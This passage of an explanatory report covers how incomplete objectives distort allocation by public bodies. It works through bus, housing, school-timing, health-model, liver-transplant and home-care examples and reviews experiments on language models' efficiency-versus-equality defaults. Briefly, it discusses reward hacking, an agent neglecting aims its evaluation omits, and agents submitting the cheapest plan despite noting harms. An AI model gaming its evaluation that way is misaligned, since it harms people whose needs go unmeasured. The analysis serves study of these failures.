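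Their second theorem shows that harm is certain when pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. Roughly, this condition holds if each aim adds less and less value per unit of resources as the agent pursues it further, and if an omitted attribute can fall low enough to outweigh the gains. The second requirement can fail in the bus example because trips cannot fall below zero. At α = 0.25, the council would rather give the dense district all the hours than keep the equal split it started with, although it would slightly prefer to give that district 98 or 99 hours.

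### When the result fails

The drain occurs only when the two aims compete for resources. Economists call two tasks complements when work on one makes the other easier, as *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains. If buses in the outlying district bring passengers to a busy trunk line, cutting them could lower the total number of trips, and an agent that counts only trips would then keep some of them. A planner can test for this by removing an outlying route in a simulation and checking whether trips on other routes fall.

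A public body can also forbid the agent to change anything that its objective does not mention. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, provided the objective correctly values the attributes it does mention. But this rule protects the status quo. With outlying trips held at 500, the agent can raise the total if ten hours are idle, but not if the agency already uses all its hours efficiently. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also point out that it is difficult in practice to hold constant a large and partly unknown set of attributes.

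Their other remedy is to revise the objective regularly. At each review, officials add to the objective the attributes that would currently yield the most value per unit of resources. The agent will then improve matters for a while, as long as it wastes nothing and does not change the world too quickly between reviews. In the example with α = 0.5, officials would stop moving hours at 80, the best split. They would still be setting weights, because they would have to recognise which district had the stronger claim at each review, even though they would not have to write out the whole score in advance.

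An agent that optimises less thoroughly may also do less harm, and Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit how hard an agent optimises. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, study an agent that responds partly to its evaluation and partly to what the principal wants. They show that an aim outside the evaluation gets too little effort, but not necessarily none. Suppose an agent has 100 staff-hours for two equally important aims, and the benefit from each grows with the square root of the hours. The best split is 50 and 50. If the evaluation covers only one aim and drives half of the agent's behaviour, Wang and Huang's formula gives the unevaluated aim half the weight of the other, so the agent spends 80 hours on the evaluated aim and 20 on the unevaluated one. A language model may behave more like this than like an agent that spends no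 hours on the unevaluated aim, because its training has given it other priorities besides the instruction. Experiments are needed to measure how strong those priorities are.

Adding the missing aim to the objective is not enough either. Cross and colleagues report a criticism by Neth, who found the original result insightful but noted that it covers only objectives that ignore some attributes completely. An objective can also include every attribute and still be too simple. Cross and colleagues identified a condition under which such an objective can lead to catastrophe. Their result shows that these objectives exist, not that designers are likely to choose one, but the bus example shows how easily it can happen. A count of total trips includes the trips in both districts but values them equally, which is enough to leave the outlying district with no buses.

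### A rule that depends on the budget

A public body can state its priorities clearly and still get a result it did not expect when money runs short. Moon and Guha's comparison of strict ranking and fixed shares, introduced in the first section, shows how. Let $b$ be the number of places and $n_i$ the number of people in category $i$, counting from the highest priority. Under strict ranking, which Moon and Guha call hierarchical prioritization, a person in category $i$ has this chance of a place:

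$$P_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } n_1+\dots+n_i\le b,\\[4pt] \dfrac{b-(n_1+\dots+n_{i-1})}{n_i} & \text{if the places run out within category } i,\\[8pt] 0 & \text{if they run out earlier.}\end{cases}$$

Under weighted prioritization, category $i$ has a fixed weight $w_i$, and the chance is

$$P_i=\min\left(1,\ \frac{w_i\,b}{n_i\sum_j w_j}\right).$$

To see what these rules do to a group that is spread across categories, such as refugees or residents of one district, let $N_s$ be the size of group $s$ and $n_{i,s}$ the number of its members in category $i$. The share of the group that gets a place is

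$$G_s=\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_i n_{i,s}\,P_i .$$

One instruction might be to house applicants with a medical letter first and then draw lots. Of 100 applicants, 50 are long-settled residents and 50 are new arrivals. Twenty of the settled residents have a letter, but none of the new arrivals do, because they don't yet have a regular doctor. If there are 60 flats, the 20 people with letters each get one, and the other 80 applicants enter a lottery for the remaining 40. As a result, 70% of the settled residents and 50% of the new arrivals get a flat. The table shows what happens as the number of flats falls. For comparison, the last column gives the ratio when the agency reserves half the flats for people with letters and half for everyone else.

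| Flats | Settled residents housed | New arrivals housed | Ratio, strict ranking | Ratio, half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 55% | 25% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 28 | 46% | 10% | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 21 | 40.75% | 1.25% | 32.6 | 2.2 |

As the number of flats approaches 20, the new arrivals' chance approaches zero and the settled residents' chance approaches 40%. The ratio of the two chances grows without bound, but the difference never exceeds 40 percentage points. Moon and Guha suggest that an official who looks at the difference may find the rule acceptable, while an applicant is more likely to notice the ratio.

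The ratio rises this sharply only if a group is absent from the top category. If one of the 20 letters belonged to a new arrival, the ratio would stop at 19. Further cuts would not change it, because with fewer than 20 flats, only people with letters would get a flat, and both groups' rates would fall in proportion. The effect was much smaller when Moon and Guha used shelter data from a large North American city, where refugees and other residents appear among both families and single adults. With families first and housing for 5% of the shelter population, 5.5% of refugees would get a place, compared with 4.4% of everyone else, making a refugee's chance about 26% higher. Giving 70% of the weight to families and 30% to single adults reduced that advantage to 13%.

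Fixed shares pass over some high-priority applicants when places are short, and they can waste places when there are more. With 60 flats, the agency reserves 30 for 20 people, so ten stay empty in the simplest version of the rule. Either rule may have been reasonable at the budget it was written for, but an agent that applies it at another budget will make a tradeoff that nobody chose.

### Caseworkers and agents

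Caseworkers have always filled gaps like these. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate how people do this with a worker who is paid for each box carried across a room. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around one that is in the way, knowing that others would blame them for breaking it. They may also feel guilty if they broke it. If the boxes held medical equipment for injured people, the worker would probably knock the vase over. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore the vase in both cases.

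Language models have learned a lot about such norms from human writing, so an agent today would probably go around the vase. But shared norms settle only the questions on which a community broadly agrees. They forbid a caseworker to give a flat to a cousin, but they don't settle whether a family with a very low income should come before one that faces eviction on Friday, because reasonable people disagree about that. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that any coherent formula for social welfare requires a collective judgment about which values to pursue. An agent that could predict every social norm would still need someone to make that judgment.

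Caseworkers make this tradeoff differently from one another, and often from one case to the next. Suppose 50 offices give rent support to "the neediest", and each can help only the households at the top of its list. Staff in 30 offices rank households by lowest income, while staff in the other 20 rank them by most urgent eviction. A family with a moderate income and an imminent eviction gets help in only the 20 offices that rank by eviction. If a single agent takes over all 50 offices and ranks households by income, such families get no help.

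The old arrangement was also unfair, since two families in the same position could get different answers depending on where they lived. A single agent can remove that difference, and the agency can correct the agent's interpretation of "neediest" in one place instead of retraining staff in 50 offices. But someone first has to notice that the interpretation is wrong. That is harder when every office gives the same answer, because families and their lawyers no longer have conflicting decisions to compare and question.

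An agent built on a language model may interpret the same rule differently from case to case. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* tested two remedies based on American legal practice. One gives the model principles of interpretation like those judges use, and the other rewrites the rules to make them less ambiguous. Both showed initial promise in making interpretation more consistent. In allocation problems, though, consistency makes the choice of interpretation matter more, because an agent could apply one meaning of "neediest" to every case even if most of the council would have voted against it.

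## What happened when earlier systems had incomplete objectives?

Public bodies and hospitals used algorithms with incomplete objectives well before they had language models. Boston used an optimiser to plan school start times, and American hospitals used a prediction model to find patients for extra care. The British transplant service offers livers according to a survival formula, and Arkansas let an algorithm set disabled people's hours of home care. Each system had a reasonable aim but left out something that mattered a great deal to some of the people affected.

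### Boston's school start times

A school bus can make several runs in one morning if the schools it serves open at different times. Suppose 30 schools need one bus each, and ten of them start at 7:30, ten at 8:30 and ten at 9:30. Ten buses can then serve all 30. If the district moves the 7:30 schools to 8:30, it needs 20 buses for that bell, unless it also moves ten other schools into the early slot. More generally, if school $q$ needs $b_q$ buses and starts at time $s_q$, the district needs at least

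$$\max_t\ \sum_{q:\,s_q=t} b_q$$

buses, so the cheapest timetables spread the schools evenly over the morning.

In 2017, Boston wanted its high schools to start later so that teenagers could sleep longer. Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, researchers at MIT, developed algorithms for the district's start times and bus routes. WBUR (2017) reported that the resulting plan changed the times of 105 of the city's 125 schools. Most high schools would open after 8:00, and some schools for younger children as early as 7:15. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, said the goal was "to make the most equitable decisions for the entire school system".

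Boston's school district moved elementary school start times earlier to limit the cost of buses, according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017). Parents said they would have to pay for more after-school care, a cost that does not appear in a bus budget. If a new timetable saved $2 million on buses but made 2,000 families spend an extra $1,500 each, the district's accounts would show a saving, but the district and the families together would be $1 million worse off.

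Under new start times planned by Boston Public Schools, some children would have gone from a 9:30 start to a 7:15 start, and some families would have had to manage three bus schedules (The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, 2019). The district published the times only nine months before they were due to take effect. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and other groups said the changes would disproportionately harm families of colour (Metro's *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times*). Their objection was partly about what equity means, because a planner can share good start times evenly between groups and still put most of the burden of changing on parents who cannot change their working hours.

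Chang withdrew the plan on 22 December 2017. In a letter printed in Universal Hub's *BPS cancels start-time changes*, Chang maintained that the schedule would have met its academic goal but admitted that it disrupted families more than the district had intended. But withdrawing the plan also meant that fewer teenagers got a later start.

People involved have explained the failure in different ways. Bertsimas told K-12 Dive that parents find it hard to see the big picture when a change harms their own children. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, attribute the failure to stakeholders who felt excluded from the process. If Bertsimas is right, the district mainly needed to explain the benefits better. If families were excluded, it may also have needed a different plan, because they knew about harms the planners had underestimated. Chang's letter at least partly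 supports the second explanation.

Boston kept the routing algorithm. It was in its third year in 2019, and staff ran it each summer to produce a master schedule that they then adjusted by hand, according to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019). The district also kept a tool that estimates how a policy change would affect costs and equity, and how many students would be affected.

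Late buses are now the main complaint. A private contractor runs about 600 routes and has a target of 95% on-time arrivals, but one bus was late more than 150 times in the last school year, and its riders lost up to 1,933 minutes of class (Dorchester Reporter's *LATE BUSES, LOST TIME* (2026)). District officials have blamed short staffing, mechanical problems and winter weather. The target also doesn't limit how often any one bus can be late. If all 600 routes run once each morning, the contractor can meet the target while the same 30 buses are late every day.

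Delarue and Martin later worked with Zhen Lian on school start times in San Francisco. According to the Darden School of Business, they searched more than a septillion options to find thousands of reasonable schedules and built interactive tools for comparing them. The district changed start times at all 133 schools in 2021 (INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025)) and saved more than $5 million in bus costs. This suggests that involving people early helps, but San Francisco also had to comply with a new state law on start times, which probably made the old schedule harder to defend.

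### An American health model that predicted costs

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex conditions extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year.

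The software's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but it actually predicted each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Costs are easy to find in insurance records, and sicker people cost more on average. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several reasons, including practical barriers to getting care, discrimination and low trust in the health system. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

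Obermeyer and colleagues had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Someone auditing only the cost predictions would have found little wrong, because among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

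To measure the effect on who received places, the researchers simulated a correction. They took the White patient just above the threshold and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of patients above the threshold who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the size of the gap and is not a forecast of what a better model would achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no model can predict perfectly. The simulation also never swapped a White patient for a sicker White patient.

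A second experiment is more useful for choosing a target. The researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, without race, and changed only what each predicted. The table shows the share of each outcome that occurred among the 3% of patients each model ranked highest. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| What the model predicts | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
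|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital that switches from predicting total costs to predicting chronic conditions reaches about 41% more illness and nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the programme. If the programme aims to help the sickest people, the switch improves both efficiency and equity. This was possible because the original model had the wrong target, which put it below the Pareto frontier.

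The switch captures less of total costs, but that matters only if the hospital wants to find expensive patients whether or not it can help them. Avoidable costs are a more plausible financial aim, and the two models are almost equal on those. There is a real tradeoff between the second and third rows. If a hospital that mainly wants to prevent emergencies predicted chronic conditions instead, it would give up about 15% of the avoidable costs it could have reached, but it would reach more illness and more Black patients. Even the third model uses a stand-in, since the number of conditions a person has doesn't measure how much a nurse's help would improve them.

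Doctors reviewed patients who scored above the 55th percentile and could recommend them for the programme, but their review did little to correct the problem. Among the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health within each band.

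The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include improvements in a future version. Outsiders can't easily tell how far hospitals have since switched, because most of these products are proprietary.

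### The British liver transplant score

Until 2018, the British transplant service offered livers to hospitals according to geographic zones, and each hospital chose among its own patients by estimated need. The National Liver Offering Scheme replaced this for most livers from brain-dead donors. Its aims included better overall survival among people on the waiting list and more equitable access. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe it as, to their knowledge, the first scheme to offer organs by statistically predicted benefit.

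The scheme predicts how long each patient would live with the liver on offer and how long they would live without a transplant. The difference is the Transplant Benefit Score, and for most patients a higher score means an earlier offer. The prediction covers only five years. If $S_1(t)$ is the chance of being alive after $t$ years with the transplant, $S_0(t)$ the chance without it and $H$ the number of years counted, the score is in essence

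$$B_H=\int_0^H \big(S_1(t)-S_0(t)\big)\,dt,\qquad H=5 .$$

With this limit, a transplant counts as adding at most five years, however young the patient is. Suppose a 30-year-old would live three more years without a transplant and 40 with one, while a 65-year-old would live one year without it and 12 with it. The transplant would give the younger patient 37 more years and the older patient 11. But when only the first five years count, the younger patient gains two years and the older patient gains four, so the older patient gets the liver.

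| Years counted | Gain of the 30-year-old | Gain of the 65-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 7 | 9 |
| 14 | 11 | 11 |
| 20 | 17 | 11 |
| Whole life | 37 | 11 |

In this example, doubling the horizon to ten years would not change the result, because the younger patient comes out ahead only after 14 years. The US lung allocation score also required a decision about how many years to count. A short horizon is more practical because doctors can predict survival over five years much better than over 40. But a liver service that uses a short horizon cannot claim to maximise the number of years patients live.

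The scheme achieved some of its aims. Allen and colleagues found that fewer people died on the waiting list in the first two years and that survival after transplants did not get worse. Death rates also became more equal across ages, but livers that would previously have gone to younger patients went to older ones, so younger patients waited longer. They had already waited longer before 2018, according to agediscrimination.info, so the score did not create the gap, but the site reports that the gap has kept widening.

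A five-year horizon is a bad measure if the aim is to gain as many years of life as possible, because it underserves the young. But if the aim is to save people who would otherwise die soon, it is reasonable to favour patients at high risk, many of whom are older. A longer horizon would help the young but would probably mean more deaths among older people on the list. Better predictions cannot settle which aim matters more.

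The transplant service has monitored the scheme and revised the statistics behind the score. Its first attempt to update them gave unexpected results, and it looked into which year's patients the baseline model should use (NHS Blood and Transplant's *NATIONAL LIVER OFFERING SCHEME*). It chose the most recent group, registered from 2013 to 2016, and updated the score in October 2022. The policy that took effect in October 2025 still offers livers through the scheme (NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025)).

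### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for attendants who help low-income people with severe physical disabilities to live at home. Nurses used to assess each person and decide how many hours of help they should get. The state's Department of Human Services replaced this with a system called Resource Utilization Groups. An algorithm sorts people into categories based on their assessments, and each category has a set number of hours. The department wanted decisions to depend less on the individual nurse, much like the Australian government when it stopped assessors from overriding its aged-care tool.

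A group of recipients sued, saying the change had cut their hours by an average of 43% and left them without enough care, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). For someone with eight hours of help a day, that would leave about four and a half. The system treated people in the same category alike, but it did not ensure that each person had enough help to eat, wash and get out of bed.

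Officials could defend some cuts as a way to spread a limited budget. If 100 people each give up 24 of their 56 weekly hours, the state can give 75 other people 32 hours each. Whether that is an improvement depends on what someone can do with 32 hours, which a formula that counts only hours does not measure. If a person needs 50 hours to live safely at home, all 175 people may have too little, just as two months' rent support for every household kept nobody housed in the first section's example.

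The recipients challenged the switch to the algorithm on procedural grounds. Arkansas law requires an agency to announce a proposed rule and let the public comment before adopting it, and they argued that the department had not properly announced the change. A trial court found that they were likely to win and temporarily stopped the department from reducing their hours. The state Supreme Court upheld the order in November 2017. It agreed that the recipients faced irreparable harm and held that they did not have to go through the department's own appeals first. In 2018 the trial court struck down the rule because the department had not followed the required public process, and the state later moved to a different assessment system.

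Neither court had to decide how many hours each person should get. With proper notice, the department could have adopted the same algorithm legally. But a public comment period would have let recipients report that their hours were too low while officials could still change the rule.

### What carries over to AI agents

The gaps in these cases came from the people who chose the aims and measures, so an agency could easily repeat them with a more capable system. An agent told to find "high-need patients" in a hospital database might well choose cost as its measure because the data are available, which is why the manufacturer chose it. No employee would then have chosen the measure. The doctors' small corrections to the health model also suggest that staff who approve an agent's list one name at a time will not remove a bias that affects the whole list.

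Unlike these four systems, a language model asked for the cheapest school timetable may mention that parents have jobs and that young children would travel in the dark, but it could still submit the cheapest plan.

Language-model agents can also ask people what they want. Drossman and colleagues tested this on a small version of the San Francisco problem, with ten schools and three possible start times, which gives 59,049 schedules. They had language models play parents, principals and officials, each with preferences set by a hidden utility function, and generated nearly 3,500 conversations between these simulated users and agents that proposed schedules. The agents found the best schedule for their user 65% of the time in a conversation but only 17% of the time after a single exchange, even when the user tried to state everything relevant at the start. Agents may therefore be able to recover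 much of what an instruction leaves out by asking questions, although real people may be less consistent than simulated ones. Each conversation also served only one person, and in Boston, finding the perfect schedule for each parent would have produced thousands of incompatible timetables.

Agents may be harder to audit. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the bias because they had the model's inputs, its scores and the target it predicted, and they could retrain it with other targets. An auditor can rerun a fixed formula and get the same result, but an agent may choose a different measure from one week to the next, so an agency would need to record which measure the agent used for each decision.

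### Which gaps could have come to light before launch?

| Case | Kind of gap | Check before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | An aim given too little weight; a vague word, "equitable" | Show families their own school's new time before the vote |
| American health model | A measurable stand-in for the real aim | Compare how ill Black and White patients with equal scores are |
| British liver score | A measurable stand-in; two aims with no exchange rate | Recalculate offers by age with longer horizons |
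| Arkansas | An aim left out | Compare each recipient's old and new hours, and ask about the largest cuts |

The health model's manufacturer could have found its mistake most easily. The test needed only records that hospitals already had, and everyone who accepts the programme's stated aim should agree that the result is a fault. Arkansas could also have run its algorithm on current recipients before changing anyone's hours. Officials could then have visited the people facing large cuts first, to check whether the algorithm was wrong or a nurse had been too generous.

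In Boston, the planners could have calculated how far each school's start time would move, but to learn what a 7:15 start would do to a family with two jobs and three children, they would have had to ask families about specific times. Parents who supported later high school start times in principle had little reason to object until they saw their own child's schedule.

A simulation of the liver scheme could have shown in advance how many livers would go to each age group. Doctors and patients who saw the same figures could still have disagreed about whether to offer a liver to a 65-year-old who might die within a year or to a 30-year-old who had more years to gain.

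## Do language models favour efficiency or equality by default?

When an agent's instructions don't specify how to weigh efficiency against equality, its default priority decides who gets what. Researchers have tried to measure these priorities by giving language models allocation problems without saying how much each goal should count. The results seem to conflict. In one experiment, nearly all the models give up revenue to pay workers equally, while in another, models from the same developers give most of the paid work to a few recipients. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the models were asked to do and whether they were able to do it.

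### Four workers and one company

In the cleanest test, from *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025), each model assigned four tasks of different sizes to four workers in each of 30 periods. A worker's pay depended only on the size of the tasks, but the company's revenue also depended on the worker's productivity, and the most productive worker brought in 19 times as much per unit of work as the least productive.

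A smaller version shows the conflict between revenue and equal pay. Suppose two workers have productivities of 19 and 1, and each of two periods has one task of size 40 and one of size 20. If the productive worker always gets the large task, revenue is 2 × (19 × 40 + 1 × 20) = 1,560, and the workers earn 80 and 40. If they take turns, each earns 60 and revenue falls by 23% to 1,200. In the full experiment, equal pay reduces revenue by roughly 30%.

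The prompt gave the models two conflicting goals, to maximise revenue and to minimise differences in total pay, and no weights. Fish and colleagues described each result as a point $P$ made up of the revenue and the gap between the highest-paid and lowest-paid worker. They then measured how far the point lies along the line from the most equal outcome, $P_{eq}$, to the most profitable one, $P_{eff}$:

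$$s=\frac{\langle P_{eq}-P,\;P_{eq}-P_{eff}\rangle}{\lVert P_{eq}-P_{eff}\rVert^2},$$

with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1. A score near 0 means equal pay, and a score near 1 means maximum revenue.

A model could score near 0 in the main test because it cannot work out how to raise revenue. To check for this, the researchers ran the same task with a single goal, either revenue alone or equal pay alone. On a competence scale from 0 to 1, 15 of the 16 models scored at least 0.90, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, scored 0.71. So when a competent model equalises pay in the main test, it could have raised more revenue instead.

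Fifteen of the 16 models favoured equality, scoring below 0.35. GPT-4.1 scored 0.00 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.01, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 0.23. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which scored 0.69 and was among the newest models in the February 2026 version of the paper, which covers releases up to November 2025.

These averages can hide a lot of variation between runs. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.19, but every run scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8. A company that used it twice with the same instructions could get two opposite pay policies. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 also tended towards extremes, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 did almost the same thing every time.

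Fish and colleagues regard the scores mainly as a way to rank models, so 0.69 does not mean that Gemini 3 Pro Preview prefers efficiency in general. The prompt also lists equality as one of only two goals and specifies exactly how to measure it. Few public instructions are that explicit. The test covers only equal shares, not priority to the worst-off. The researchers checked the effect of small wording changes only in a separate test of patience, where adding any of 36 different names for the user made little difference.

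### Twelve recipients and a mayor

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*. They tested 20 models and found that most have a strong "utilitarian" default, putting total output ahead of equality. They kept this interpretation in the version published in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in July 2026.

In the simulation, the model is the mayor of a small town and assigns paid tasks to 12 recipients, which are smaller language models of varying ability. A recipient earns a commission whether or not it succeeds, so its welfare rises with the number of tasks it gets. The tasks are maths problems or questions that require several facts, arranged in 63 sequences of 50. If a recipient fails, the mayor can give the task to another. A run lasts about 100 rounds. The researchers grouped the tasks so that the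 same recipients do well throughout a sequence, which keeps efficiency and equality in conflict.

The researchers measured efficiency as the return, which is the number of correct answers divided by the computing cost. They measured fairness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient got, and multiplied the two measures to get an overall score. If six of the 12 recipients shared all the work equally, fairness would be 0.5. The table compares some of the models with the researchers' simple baseline rules.

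| Allocator | Fairness (1 − Gini) | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: recipient with the fewest tasks so far | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: recipients with the highest return so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (best model score) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (highest model return) | 0.45 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Grok 4 | 0.62 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
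| GPT-5, high setting (lowest model score) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Rule: any of the six recipients with the highest return | 0.53 | 34.3 | 17.0 |

All 20 models spread the work less evenly than random choice did, which fits the "utilitarian" reading. But a utilitarian allocator should also produce a lot of output, and no model reached a return of 70, while the efficiency rule reached 122. Random choice scored higher than 15 of the 20 models. Grok 4 produced barely more output than random choice, and the rule that favours whoever has had the fewest tasks produced more output than Grok 4 and spread the work more evenly.

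Even the better models seem to be below the Pareto frontier. If a mayor used the equal-spreading rule for half the tasks and the efficiency rule for the other half, and each half produced the same number of correct answers, the return would be about 2 / (1/38.9 + 1/122.2) = 59 and fairness would be about 0.60. Both are slightly better than DeepSeek-V3's results. By the same rough arithmetic, some mix of the two rules could match the return of any of the 20 models while spreading the work more evenly. So the models mostly concentrated work without gaining enough efficiency to justify it.

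One likely reason is that they relied on reputation. The opening prompt lists the recipients' scores on standard tests but not their costs, and a recipient with excellent scores can be expensive to run. How often Grok 4 chose a recipient correlated at 0.88 with those initial scores but at only 0.26 with the return the recipient achieved. For GPT-4o the figures were 0.55 and 0.80. A mayor that chose among the top six recipients, the better half, raised the return by less than one point over random choice (last row of the table). Only a few recipients produce high returns, so a model that doesn't find them allocates unequally for little extra return.

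Limited memory may also have contributed. To save space, the researchers kept only the three most recent rounds of the conversation. Each round's feedback included running totals for every recipient, so the models still had access to information about who had received little work, but they lost their earlier reasoning and any plan to rotate the tasks.

When Shi and colleagues limited the models' explanations to a single sentence, eight of nine models spread the work less evenly, and they concluded that models become more utilitarian when they think less. But the return rose in only five of the nine. Hunyuan-TurboS's fairness fell from 0.45 to 0.26 and its return from 69 to 47, which looks more like poor planning than a stronger preference for efficiency.

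They also added persuasive messages to the prompts of ten models. Promising rewards for an equal distribution and threatening penalties for an unequal one each raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered the return by six or seven points. Evidence-based appeals to norms and appeals to fairness as a value in itself had much weaker effects. Claude Sonnet 4 reacted most strongly to threats, which raised its fairness by 0.23 and lowered its return by 18 points. Promising DeepSeek-V3 a reward improved both measures, which is possible only because its original allocations were below the frontier.

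Several models took part in both experiments, and their results are hard to reconcile with a fixed default.

| Model | Pay experiment (0 = equality, 1 = efficiency) | Mayor experiment, fairness (random choice: 0.82) | Mayor experiment, return (efficiency rule: 122) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.03 | 0.44 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 69 |
| o4-mini | 0.07 | 0.45 | 61 |
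| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 48 |
| GPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.44 | 47 |

GPT-4.1 equalised pay almost perfectly but distributed the mayor's tasks about as unequally as if six recipients had done everything. In the pay experiment, it was told to minimise a specific gap, and it could easily work out how productive each worker was and keep notes between periods. In the mayor experiment, it was told to allocate work "fairly and efficiently" and to consider the members' capabilities, which a model could take to mean that capable people should get more. Shi and colleagues also don't report testing whether the models could maximise the return if told to do only that. The pay experiment is therefore better evidence about priorities, while the mayor experiment is probably closer to what happens when an agency gives an agent a vague instruction and a complicated job.

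### Dividing goods between people

In a fair-division problem, a model divides a few items among people who value them differently. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gave four models ten such problems from an earlier survey of people, and asked for the fairest allocation 100 times per problem. In one problem, three people share three items and five units of money.

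| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person gets the item with their own number and the money goes to person 2, everyone ends up with exactly 45, for a total of 135. The highest possible total is 140, but then person 3 gets both items 1 and 3, and person 1 gets at most the money. Perfect equality therefore lowers the total by less than 4%. In the survey, 55% of people proposed the equal solution, but GPT-4o proposed it in only 8% of its answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 in none.

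Equality can reduce efficiency more when there is no money to compensate for unequal shares, because the only equal allocation may require throwing an item away. In a problem with exactly one perfectly equal allocation, 33% of people still proposed it. GPT-4o proposed it in one of 100 answers, and the other models never did. The models more often proposed envy-free allocations, in which nobody prefers another person's share, or allocations on the Pareto frontier.

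Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) confirmed the lean towards efficiency on a much larger scale in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*. They randomly generated tens of thousands of problems, each involving two to ten people, and told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide the items "fairly". They compared the results with the allocation that maximises the Nash product, which corresponds to an inequality aversion of α = 1.

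| Allocator | Share of the highest possible total | Degree of envy-freeness up to one item |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 17% |
| Nash product | 86% | 100% |

An allocation passes the relaxed test of envy-freeness up to one item if removing a single item from the envied person's share would eliminate any envy. A degree of 35% means that the person with the strongest grievance values their own share about a third as much as what the other person would have left after that removal. The Nash solution always passes the test and gives up only six to eight percentage points more of the total. The gap was widest when some people put higher values on everything, because maximising the total then means giving them nearly all the items.

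These models' apparent preference for efficiency over fairness may partly reflect how much easier efficiency is to achieve. A model can get the highest total by giving each item to the person who values it most, but to rule out envy it has to compare whole shares with one another, and Cookson and colleagues had told the models not to write out any reasoning. Hosseini and Khanna examined the models' explanations and found that the models typically handed out items one at a time to people who valued them highly, and often made logical errors.

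In a further experiment, Hosseini and Khanna separated the models' preferences from their ability to construct allocations. They showed the models a menu of four or five finished allocations and asked for the fairest. GPT-4o, which had almost never produced the equal allocation itself, chose it more than 60% of the time in all five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it more than 70% of the time in four of them. So these two models seem to have favoured equality but been unable to construct it. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 chose the equal allocation less than 2% of the time even from a menu, and Gemini usually picked the one with the highest total. Gemini, at least, does seem to prioritise efficiency.

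Hosseini and Khanna gave four models a persona that cares about minimising inequality, but this worked poorly. GPT-4o produced an equal allocation in about 17% of its answers, and the other three models almost never did. Working through an example first helped GPT-4o and Claude on only some problems.

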